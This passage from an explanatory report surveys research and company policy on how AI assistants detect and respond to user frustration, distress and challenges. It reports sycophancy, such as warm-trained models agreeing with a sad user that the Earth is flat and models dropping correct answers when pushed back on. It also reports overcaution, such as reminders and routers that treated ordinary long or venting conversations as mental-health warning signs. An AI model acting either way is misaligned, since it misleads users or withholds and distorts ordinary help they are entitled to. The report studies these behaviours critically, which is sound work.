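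The mathematics results went in opposite directions for the two models, so there is no general rule that anger makes answers worse. A developer has to test the particular model, preferably with emotional text at the end of the message as well as at the beginning.

### Training a model to be warm

A company whose users are often frustrated might train its assistant to be warmer to everyone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

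The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors on all four tests: 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for the model and test, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.4 points. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse cases.

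The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points, but anger did not change it significantly. This is only partly reassuring for frustrated users, because warm models were still less accurate than the originals when the user was angry, by roughly the usual amount.

Warm models did even worse relative to the originals when users stated a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France. Their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the users also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

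These figures come from the version published in *Nature* in April 2026. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), compared 11.9 with a baseline of 6.8 and so reported that sadness nearly doubled the gap. The published version uses the adjusted baseline of 7.4, which makes the increase 60%.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and unemotional, to check whether any kind of training would have raised error rates in the same way. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so a concise style didn't generally make answers less accurate. Reply length also explains little of the warm models' increase in errors. Their replies were somewhat shorter than the originals',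 but adjusting for this reduced the average increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

### Is warmth the cause?

Shi and colleagues wrote their October 2026 paper largely as a reply to the preprint. They argue that the models lost accuracy because the training conversations were unlike the test questions, a problem known as distribution shift. A model trained on long, casual chats may get worse at short factual questions, whatever the tone of the replies.

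They tested this by training two versions of each of three small models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, one with the original replies and one with warm rewrites. On many tests, training on the original replies lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions, for example, fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. On the four tests that correspond to those in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the warm version equalled or beat the version trained on original replies in eight of 12 comparisons.

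This is good evidence that training can reduce accuracy without any added warmth. It is harder to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and mostly kept their accuracy. Part of the difference may be that rewriting improved the old ChatGPT replies in ways unrelated to tone, which would make the version trained on the originals look worse by comparison. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and only small models.

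Some of their own results suggest that warmth does reduce accuracy. When they prompted GPT-4o-mini to write like a close and supportive friend, its score on school mathematics fell to 84.6%, from 91.5% with a plain prompt. Its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, though some of that drop may come from a scoring rule that required an exact match. A prompt doesn't retrain the model, so distribution shift in the training data can't explain either drop. With Llama, the same prompt halved the score on medical reasoning but raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions helped a weaker model organise its work.

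Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set whose topics matched the tests. Warm replies no longer did much harm on most tests, as their theory predicts. But the models became less honest on a test that pressures them to contradict what they believe:

| Model | Before training | After training on warm replies | After training on replies with a tone suited to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
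| Llama 3.1 | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The last two columns come from training on the same user messages, so differences in topic can't explain the gap between them. The suited tone was direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm only for emotional support. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded one model mainly for empathy, and its scores on trivia and honesty each fell by about six points, but they ran this experiment only once.

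The reply's title therefore goes further than its results. Warmth is one cause of the losses that Ibrahim and colleagues found, though it may not be the main one. Shi and colleagues conclude something similar, describing warmth as neither uniformly helpful nor uniformly harmful.

The most useful result for frustrated users may come from a prompt called "selective empathy", which told the model to acknowledge feelings in one or two sentences, correct wrong assumptions directly and then concentrate on the answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.4% on mathematics and 74.6% on trivia, close to or above its scores with the plain prompt. A brief acknowledgement seems to do little harm to accuracy, while constant warmth can do more.

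Neither paper measured agreement with a frustrated user over several turns. Shi and colleagues' main test of sycophancy used opinion questions on philosophy, politics and research, most of which have no agreed answer, so it can't measure whether warm models endorse factual errors, the more serious problem in Ibrahim and colleagues' results.

### When the user challenges an answer

Frustrated users often dispute what the assistant has told them. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, tested how five models respond to such challenges. They used 2,511 mathematics problems with a clear answer and 2,600 that can't be solved, usually because information is missing. After each reply they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the specific answer was correct, or suggested another one by asking "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because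 it wasn't the right answer to any of the problems.

The ranges below cover the three kinds of challenge on the solvable problems.

| Model | Kept a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | Up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

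GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely abandoned a correct answer, but they also rarely corrected a wrong one. DeepSeek often changed its answer whether it was right or wrong. The correction rates for the best models are rough because those models made few mistakes. Claude's rate, for example, is based on only about 50 wrong answers.

DeepSeek's readiness to change is expensive when most of its answers are right. It solved 95% of the problems at first. Out of 100 answers, "Are you sure?" would lead it to abandon about 41 correct ones and fix about three wrong ones. (The paper's appendix gives DeepSeek an average accuracy of only 37% after the challenges, which doesn't fit the rates in the table. By either account it gave way far too often.)

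Real users, however, are more likely to challenge an answer when it looks wrong. At DeepSeek's rates, reconsidering would do more good than harm if more than about 40% of the challenged answers were wrong. A model that almost never changes its answers would be the worse choice for users who object only when they have good reason.

Claude's firmness also depended on whether the problem was solvable. It kept nearly all its correct answers to solvable problems, but after the misleading suggestion it answered "36" on 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable ones. GPT-4o showed no such tendency. Claude may be easier to sway when it has no firm answer. Many everyday requests also lack a firm answer because the user has left something out.

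This study used only calm challenges, so it shows how models respond to pushback but not whether anger makes them give in more often.

### What an angry correction tells the assistant

At turn 5 of the file-renaming session, the user writes, "That's three times I've said it. Nothing to install. This is really annoying." The assistant can check its script against the condition "Nothing to install." The script needs a package, so the user is right and the assistant has to change the script. The correction would be just as sound if the user had made it politely.

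"This is really annoying" describes how the user feels. It doesn't identify a fault in the script or give a reason to prefer one solution over another. If it were the whole message, the assistant would have reason to reread the conversation for mistakes, but no reason to change anything until it found one.

A user's anger is a reason to check an answer again, but not enough reason to change it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong and that 30% of the wrong answers make the user angry. Another 10% of the right answers also make the user angry, perhaps because the reply is too long or the user has had a bad day. Users then get angry after three wrong answers and nine right ones. An angry message therefore raises the chance that the answer was wrong from 10% to 25%, which justifies checking it. But an assistant that changed its answer whenever the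 user got angry would lose nine right answers and fix at most three wrong ones.

An angry correction can also be mistaken. Suppose the user replies to the five-line script that solves the problem with, "pathlib is a package! I told you I can't install anything!" The user really can't install anything, but pathlib comes with Python, so the script already works within that limit. The assistant might apologise and write a longer script without pathlib to calm the user. It would do better to say, "pathlib is part of Python, so there's nothing to install," and leave the script unchanged. If the user had pasted an error message instead, the assistant would have new evidence. The machine might have a very old version of Python, in which case the script would need to change.

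None of these studies tested what happens when a user angrily disputes an answer the model has just given. Researchers could test this by taking conversations in which the assistant's last answer was either right or wrong and having the user dispute it calmly or angrily, with the wording otherwise identical. The user's tone should not change how often the model accepts valid corrections or rejects invalid ones. If the model gave up more right answers when the user was angry, that would be sycophancy. If it also fixed more wrong ones, anger might be making it reconsider everything, and the researchers would have to weigh the wrong answers it fixed against the right ones it gave up.

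## What happens when a model reads too much into a user's mood?

Over-reading a user's mood means attributing an emotion to the user without enough evidence and acting on it. Usually, the assistant picks up a weak cue, draws a confident conclusion and writes a reply that reveals it. The user then has to ignore the remark, correct it or argue with it, as well as deal with the task.

In the file-renaming session, the weak cue could be "shorter" at turn 11. Suppose the assistant replies, "I can tell this has been stressful. Let's slow down and take it one step at a time." This gives the user more text when they wanted less, which can cause the frustration the assistant wrongly assumed. If they answer, "I'm not stressed, just make it shorter", a detector may count "stressed" and the repeated request as further signs of frustration.

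Most of the harm comes from how the assistant visibly responds. An assistant that wrongly suspected frustration but only shortened the script would still have given the user what they asked for. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of how people perceive empathy in long conversations with an AI, participants were often frustrated when they asked only for facts and the assistant offered advice. One participant came to want more empathy but "in a more subtle way", with answers and formatting that suited what they had shared.

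### Reassurance nobody asked for

When OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model on March 3, 2026, it acknowledged in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing or make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The new model used fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, some Reddit users felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT treated ordinary requests for information as signs of panic. Some cancelled their subscriptions. The article doesn't say how many people complained.

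OpenAI illustrated the change from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant with the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user hadn't said they felt broken. GPT-5.3 Instant began by saying that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, and then listed reasons. OpenAI called the old opening unnecessary and unhelpful.

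The new reply gets to the point sooner, but it still makes assumptions. Its first sentence reassures the user that people who struggle usually have nothing wrong with them, and a later heading reads "You might not be the problem". The reply describes what the user wants from relationships "based on how you talk about" them, although the question is only eight words long. It also mentions that the user is about to move to New York, so it may have drawn on earlier conversations.

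OpenAI said that problems with tone, relevance and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks. A test that checks only facts could give both replies about the same score. The announcement gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but only examples for the change in tone. Developers could measure over-reading by counting unwarranted remarks about mood, as in the paired test of calm, frustrated and terse messages.

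### Reminders in long Claude conversations

Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which publishes the instructions Claude receives at the start of a chat, confirms that Anthropic added reminders to some long conversations in 2025. According to the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Claude may forget its instructions over a long conversation, so Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message. Claude should follow them if they are relevant and otherwise continue normally.

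*The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald's essay in UX Magazine, quotes the reminder's instructions for Claude to skip praise, evaluate users' ideas critically and watch for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or "loss of attachment with reality". The published prompts contain almost the same passage on mental health, which supports Fitzgerald's account.

Anthropic had good reasons to worry about long conversations. When it announced grants for research on wellbeing, it explained that a person in distress might not mention self-harm right away, so the need for caution may become clear only later. In December 2025, it also reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of conversations with several turns. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on single messages and 86% on conversations. The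 two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole gap.

Many of the complaints arose because users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning. Fitzgerald argues that the reminder treated long conversations as suspicious in themselves and made people feel watched. One user quoted in the essay said every long conversation with Claude had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. The essay is polemical and relies on unnamed users, so it doesn't show how common such experiences were.

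A long conversation is a very weak sign of mental illness, since people also have long conversations when writing a book or fixing a program. The reminder told Claude to act only if it noticed symptoms, but an instruction to look for symptoms, placed right after the user's latest message, could make a model more likely to find them in ordinary text. This is only a plausible explanation, although Shi and colleagues found that an emotional sentence distracted one small model much more at the end of a message than at the beginning.

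Fitzgerald wants such mechanisms to work invisibly. Users then wouldn't have to read the instructions, but they could still notice that Claude had become colder, and they would have less idea why.

The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, also in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, still lists the reminder but adds safeguards against over-reading. It states that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not detachment from reality and tells Claude to avoid condescending assumptions about users' abilities or judgment. These safeguards matter because frustrated users often dispute answers.

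Training a model to push back more can also make it read too much into a user's mood. Anthropic tested whether newer models would correct course in old conversations where Claude may have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushback, which could sometimes "feel excessive to the user".

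### Sending emotional messages to another model

OpenAI took a different approach in September 2025. It announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen (quoted in Reece, 2025). Reasoning models take longer to work out their answers. Reece welcomed the plan, arguing that mental health problems deserve the best available model, like any other hard problem.

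Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave a broader description of the system in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said it could switch models, message by message, when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

Many paying users objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the system off or easily tell when it had switched models. According to The Decoder, users said minor things triggered it, including venting about work, emotional remarks with no suicidal intent, and fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Venting about work is similar to what a frustrated user does with an assistant.

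The conversations OpenAI most wants to catch are rare. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also says that a system needs to "tolerate some false positives" to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. OpenAI was describing how it measures these conversations, but a router also has to accept some false positives to catch them.

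Suppose 500 of a million messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would find 450 of the 500 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm does little harm if it only makes the answer slightly slower, but it does more if the reply treats someone complaining about their boss as a patient.

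Users of both Claude and ChatGPT complained that the system had treated ordinary behaviour as a warning sign. Claude's users also complained about being able to see the safety mechanism, while ChatGPT's users complained about not being able to see it, so changing its visibility would not have satisfied both groups.

### Whom do models misread?

Some people are much more likely than others to trigger a false alarm. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion detectors on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half had many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Only African American AAVE speakers labeled the emotions in those tweets.

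SpanEmo, a widely used emotion detector, wrongly reported anger in 25% of anger-free tweets with few features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and in 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but 2.8 times as often in tweets with many AAVE features as in tweets with few. It also missed joy four times as often in tweets with many AAVE features.

Part of the reason was that swearing influenced the models' labels more than the AAVE speakers' labels. The speakers were better placed to judge when it was friendly or just emphatic. The keyword filter in Claude Code could have a similar bias, since it also reacts to profanity. The exact ratios may not apply to messages people send to assistants today, because the tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and only one or two people labelled each AAVE-heavy tweet.

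People writing in a second language may face a related problem. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) gave six models 145 emails by learners of Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of the same emails. All six models rated the learners as less fluent, less competent and less warm. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the learners' competence 0.62 points lower, compared with 0.57 for Japanese readers. On warmth, every model showed a smaller gap than the readers did. The study did not measure perceived anger, but an assistant that finds a writer less friendly might also be quicker to see hostility in a short message.

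A model can read too much into a user's mood in one language and too little in another. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026), language models classified negative French product reviews more accurately than positive ones, which suggests a risk of false alarms. A smaller classifier had the opposite bias in Japanese and missed indirect criticism. *ADAB* (2026) tested language models' judgments of politeness in Arabic, and up to 48% of their errors were polite or impolite texts labelled as neutral. A company can't assume that a detector tuned on English messages will make the same kinds of mistakes in other languages.

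There is less measured evidence on disability and a blunt personal style. *NeuroBridge* (2025) describes a tool that helps non-autistic people understand autistic communication, and one of its scenarios is a direct statement that unintentionally seems rude. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic people reviewed advice that models gave to users who had disclosed their autism. One said the replies seemed to "imply the person is broken", although many liked more specific advice. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'*, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, has said that Claude can become overcautious when users are harsh. A naturally blunt person might therefore get more hesitant answers even if Claude never mentions their mood. None of these sources reports how often models misread calm but blunt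 messages.

A model can also identify an emotion correctly but invent its cause. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White", to social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. They checked whether six models' replies attributed the distress to the writer's identity when the post did not.

The table shows how often two of the models did so for one set of 500 posts.

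| Identity in the added sentence | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority identities, average | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Marginalised identities, average | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| Immigrant | 34% | 20% |

In one pair of replies, the reply to a White writer mentioned "financial worries", and the reply to an immigrant mentioned "your immigration status" instead. The other four models made this kind of substitution less often. All six recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources at nearly the same rate whatever the writer's identity, so a standard safety test would have missed the difference.

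Instructions developed with a clinician reduced such explanations to less than 1% of replies on average. They also made the models refer to users' identities less often overall, which could remove some useful support. Goel and colleagues note that an unsupported explanation may still be true. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it blames a user's frustration on a long day when the real cause is a broken script it wrote.

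### Missing someone in real distress

An assistant that ignored emotion would avoid over-reading a user's mood but could miss someone in danger, which is far worse than making an irritating remark. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), four models detected an average of 36.9% of explicit crisis signals and 13.8% of indirect ones, such as "don't know how much longer". The test had only 17 scenarios, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

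Newer models recognise crises more often, but their responses are often still incomplete. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising a crisis. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met all of those criteria, it still left out at least one recommended action, such as naming a particular crisis service. In a sample of 200 such conversations, only 5.5% offered no route to human help.

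Every user in DistressBench is in distress, so the benchmark can't penalise a model for seeing distress where there is none. A developer who trained a model only to score well on it could make over-reading worse without noticing. The test set also needs ordinary complaints, dark fiction and blunt requests.

Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) found that emotion classifiers made more errors on men's posts than on women's. Their paper, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used 1.7 million posts whose writers had tagged their own moods. The gap was smallest for "annoyed", "frustrated" and "angry" and among the largest for "lonely". A detector could therefore work about equally well for men's and women's frustration but miss more of men's loneliness. The posts date from 2011 to 2019, and the study didn't include the largest language models.

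### Why frustration and distress need different detectors

A safety system can go wrong when it reacts to agitation. In DistressBench, one model, as served by its provider, returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user was escalating but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues describe this as a filter "aimed at the wrong signal". A detector that relies on emotional intensity could have a similar flaw, giving a high score to someone shouting about a software package and a low one to someone calmly describing a plan to end their life.

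| | Frustration with a task | Serious distress |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to look for | Repeated conditions, rejected answers and complaints about the assistant's work | Signs of self-harm, hopelessness or losing touch with reality, however calm the wording |
| Usual cause | The assistant's replies | The person's life or health |
| Cost of a false alarm | An irritating remark or an unwanted change | An unnecessary and possibly insulting intervention |
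| Cost of a miss | More wasted time | Possibly a life |
| Main response | Fix the work | Express concern and offer a route to human help |

Responding to a crisis and remarking on frustration also need different thresholds. Let p be the probability that the person has the problem, M the harm of missing it, and F the harm of a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If missing a person in crisis is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should respond whenever the probability exceeds 1%. If wrongly remarking on frustration is as bad as failing to mention it, the assistant should do so only above 50%. Using 1% for both would make it comment on almost everyone's mood, while using 50% for both would make it miss many people in danger.

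A system that reacts to weak signs of distress works best when its response is mild. Claude.ai has a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm, and it shows a banner with helplines and other human support when the classifier detects a possible risk. The classifier also flags fiction on these subjects, but a novelist can ignore a banner more easily than a reply that has turned into counselling.

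Some messages could be about the task or about something more serious. A user who writes "I can't do this any more" after a third failed script probably means the script, but may not. OpenAI found that even clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. The assistant could reasonably provide a working script and add, "If you meant more than the script, we can talk about that too." Someone who meant only the script can easily ignore the offer.

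## When should an assistant act on signs of frustration?

An assistant should act on a sign of frustration when the likely benefit outweighs the harm of being wrong, which varies greatly by action. If the user is actually calm, rereading the conversation for a requirement the assistant missed does almost no harm, but telling them they seem upset may annoy them. Much of the disagreement about adapting to frustration comes from treating these actions as a single choice.

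### Four positions

An assistant could infer the user's mood and adapt without saying so, ignore the mood and fix the problem with the task, make only the changes the user asks for, or ask the user what they want and perhaps offer to connect them with a person.

The case for silent adaptation is that dissatisfied people often don't complain. In the study by Jin and colleagues, people's private notes contained more than twice as many cases of dissatisfaction as their messages did. A good shop assistant also speeds up for an impatient customer without announcing it, and a wrong guess does little harm if it only makes an answer slightly shorter. But users can't correct a guess they don't know about, and the assistant may misjudge what they want as well as how they feel. The simulated traveller who wrote briefly, for example, mainly wanted a say in the final choice. People may also resent hidden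 changes once they notice them, as happened when ChatGPT began switching models.

One argument for ignoring mood is that frustration comes from a blocked goal, so removing the obstacle deals with the cause. This approach needs no frustration detector, and it fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that competence reduced frustration more than warmth did. However, a user's anger can help an assistant find the obstacle, because it is a reason to recheck the last answer. An assistant that ignores mood also has little to offer when it can't solve the problem, and it may seem cold to someone who has just said they are fed up.

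Adapting only to explicit requests keeps the user in control and creates no record of their mood. It is also easy to test, because if the user writes "shorter", a tester can count the words. But it makes an already frustrated user do more work. In the file-renaming session, the user asked for a short script at turn 1 and had to ask again at turn 11. Requests can also be unclear. "Shorter" could refer to the code, the explanation or both, and to one reply or all later ones.

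Asking the user lets the assistant avoid guessing, but a tired user then has to write another message, and people often leave clarifying questions unanswered. "Are you frustrated?" also has much the same drawback as a remark about mood. "Did you only mean no to the undo option?" is safer because the answer is useful even if the user is calm. The assistant can also offer to transfer the user to a human employee, who may be able to do things it can't, such as approve a refund. This works only where a company has such an employee, and AI agents tend to overuse the option, especially with impatient users.

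An assistant should first fix any visible mistake, because this helps both frustrated and calm users. It should then follow explicit requests, which it can do without guessing how the user feels. The positions differ most when the assistant sees only a hint that something is wrong, with no visible mistake or explicit request.

### How sure does the assistant need to be?

The comparison used earlier for responding to a crisis works for any of these actions. Let p be the probability that the user is frustrated, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the cost of acting if they aren't. Acting is worthwhile when:

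p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose silently shortening a reply helps a frustrated user by 2 units and harms a calm user by 1, because the calm user may lose an explanation they wanted. The assistant should then shorten its reply if the probability that the user is frustrated is above 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%. If a remark about the user's mood helps a frustrated user by only 1 unit and harms a calm user by 4, the assistant should make it only if that probability is above 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

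The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of B to C matters. All the values in this table are illustrative.

| Action | B | C | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the conversation for ignored conditions | 4 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Ask a short question about the task | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Shorten the reply silently | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Add a line offering a person | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Remark on the user's mood | 1 | 4 | 80% |
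| Transfer the user to a person without asking | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Few detectors are precise enough to justify the stronger actions. In the phone-call study, GPT-4o with two examples had 92% precision, enough to justify even a remark about the user's mood. But if users were frustrated in only 5% of conversations, its flags would justify nothing stronger than a shorter reply or an offer to connect the user to a person, and Llama 3.1's flags would justify only a recheck.

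The decision is harder in open-ended chat. In Saito and colleagues' ChatGPT data, the best detectors had an average precision of about 33%, and they detected dissatisfaction rather than frustration. That precision is borderline for shortening a reply and far too low for commenting on a user's mood. An assistant should rarely tell users how they feel unless they have already said so, as the user does at turn 5 ("This is really annoying").

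### Where the rule is weak

Nobody has measured B and C, and plausible changes to them change the thresholds a lot. If shortening a reply might remove a warning about lost files, C could be 6 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold from 33% to 75%. If calm users like shorter replies too, C is negative and the assistant doesn't need a detector.

The benefit also depends on the cause of the frustration. If length is the problem for only half of frustrated users, and the others gain nothing from a shorter reply, the average value of B falls from 2 to 1 and the threshold rises to 50%.

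The rule compares each action with doing nothing, so an action that passes isn't necessarily the best one. At a probability of 90%, shortening and a remark about mood both pass, but shortening has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, while the remark has only 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5.

A detector's score may not match the actual probability that a user is frustrated. When a language model gives 80% as its confidence, the share of such users who are frustrated may be higher or lower. A developer has to check the scores against labelled conversations from the same product, and check again when the users or the model change.

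An average can also hide harm to particular people. Suppose 85% of an assistant's remarks about mood are correct overall, but only 50% are correct for people who often swear in a friendly way. By the values in the table, a remark is worth an average of +0.25 across all users but −1.5 for that group, so the rule would approve the remarks even though they harm that group on average.

Finally, the calculation treats the inference itself as harmless. Some people would object to a program estimating their mood even if its estimates were always right and improved its replies.

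### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The October 27, 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, made reply length a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction (OpenAI, 2025). Context could override a guideline without an explicit request, so a model could silently shorten its replies to an impatient user. OpenAI also told the model to avoid unsolicited personal comments, not to diagnose people, and to be friendly without "therapy speak", and it treated one apology per context as enough.

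In one of its examples, a new birdwatcher complains that small birds "zip away so quickly it's frustrating". In the recommended reply, the assistant agrees that such birds can be tricky, suggests two species and asks where the user has seen them. It acknowledges the difficulty without discussing the user's feelings. But the birds caused this frustration, and an assistant that caused the user's frustration would also need to fix its mistake.

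The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the detailed style guidance and has models adapt their style to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Developers therefore have fewer specific rules about tone to rely on and have to test what the model does.

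KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises the guidance on context added in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. The model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. The model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. When something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask.

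In the file-renaming session, this means the model should apply "shorter" to the current work but shouldn't remember the user as someone who always wants short answers, let alone as an impatient person. The 2025 version also told the model to assume, when in doubt, that earlier context was still relevant. By that rule, the word "short" in the user's first message already applied to every later script, and the model could act on it without any signs of frustration.

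Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions similar in philosophy. He quotes a new passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. It also criticises models that follow instructions only literally. It suggests that a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but should leave the decision to them. By Mowshowitz's account, the guidance also favours using context silently or naturally where possible, which would allow an assistant to change the length of its replies without mentioning it. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a user who might be frustrated but hasn't asked for anything.

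OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so these rules describe its goals and may not match what users experience.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, consider standards that users haven't stated, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should also care about people's wellbeing without being paternalistic, and may set boundaries in cases of insult or sustained abuse.

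In several of its published system prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that if a person seems unhappy with its replies, it can respond normally and mention the thumbs-down button for sending feedback to Anthropic. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also tells Claude to admit its mistakes and work to fix them without apologizing excessively, and to avoid becoming increasingly submissive if a user becomes abusive.

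This is close to ignoring the user's mood and fixing the task. It fits the finding that extra apologies gave agents no clear advantage with impatient simulated users. The thumbs-down button is less useful to the user because it may help Anthropic improve a later model but won't fix the script they need now. Under the guidance on abuse, Claude must also tell an insult from a blunt correction. "That's three times I've said it" is an accurate complaint, and a reply about respectful conversation would make things worse.

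### What does EU law cover?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, restricts some systems that infer emotions, depending largely on the data they use. Article 3 defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data, such as an image of someone's face, is personal data produced by technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The words of a typed complaint are not normally biometric data, but the sound of a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing can be.

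Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It makes no exception for people who consent or for systems that infer emotions only to give better answers. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission interpreted it as limited to such data in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. Under that interpretation, the ban covers inferring emotions from keystrokes but not from written text. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly.

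| Evidence of frustration | At work or in education | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Words of a typed message | Outside the ban, according to the guidelines | Not emotion recognition as the Act defines it |
| Typing rhythm | Banned | Allowed, with duties |
| Tone of voice | Banned | Allowed, with duties |
| Face or posture | Banned | Allowed, with duties |

A coding agent at a European company could therefore use the words "This is really annoying" as evidence of frustration. If it inferred frustration from how an employee hit the keys, it would probably break the law, even if it only shortened its replies in response. A school would face the same problem with a tutor like AutoTutor, whose affect-sensitive version monitored learners' faces and posture. The ban also depends on whose emotions the system infers. Under the guidelines, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect customers' anger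 but not to track its employees' emotions.

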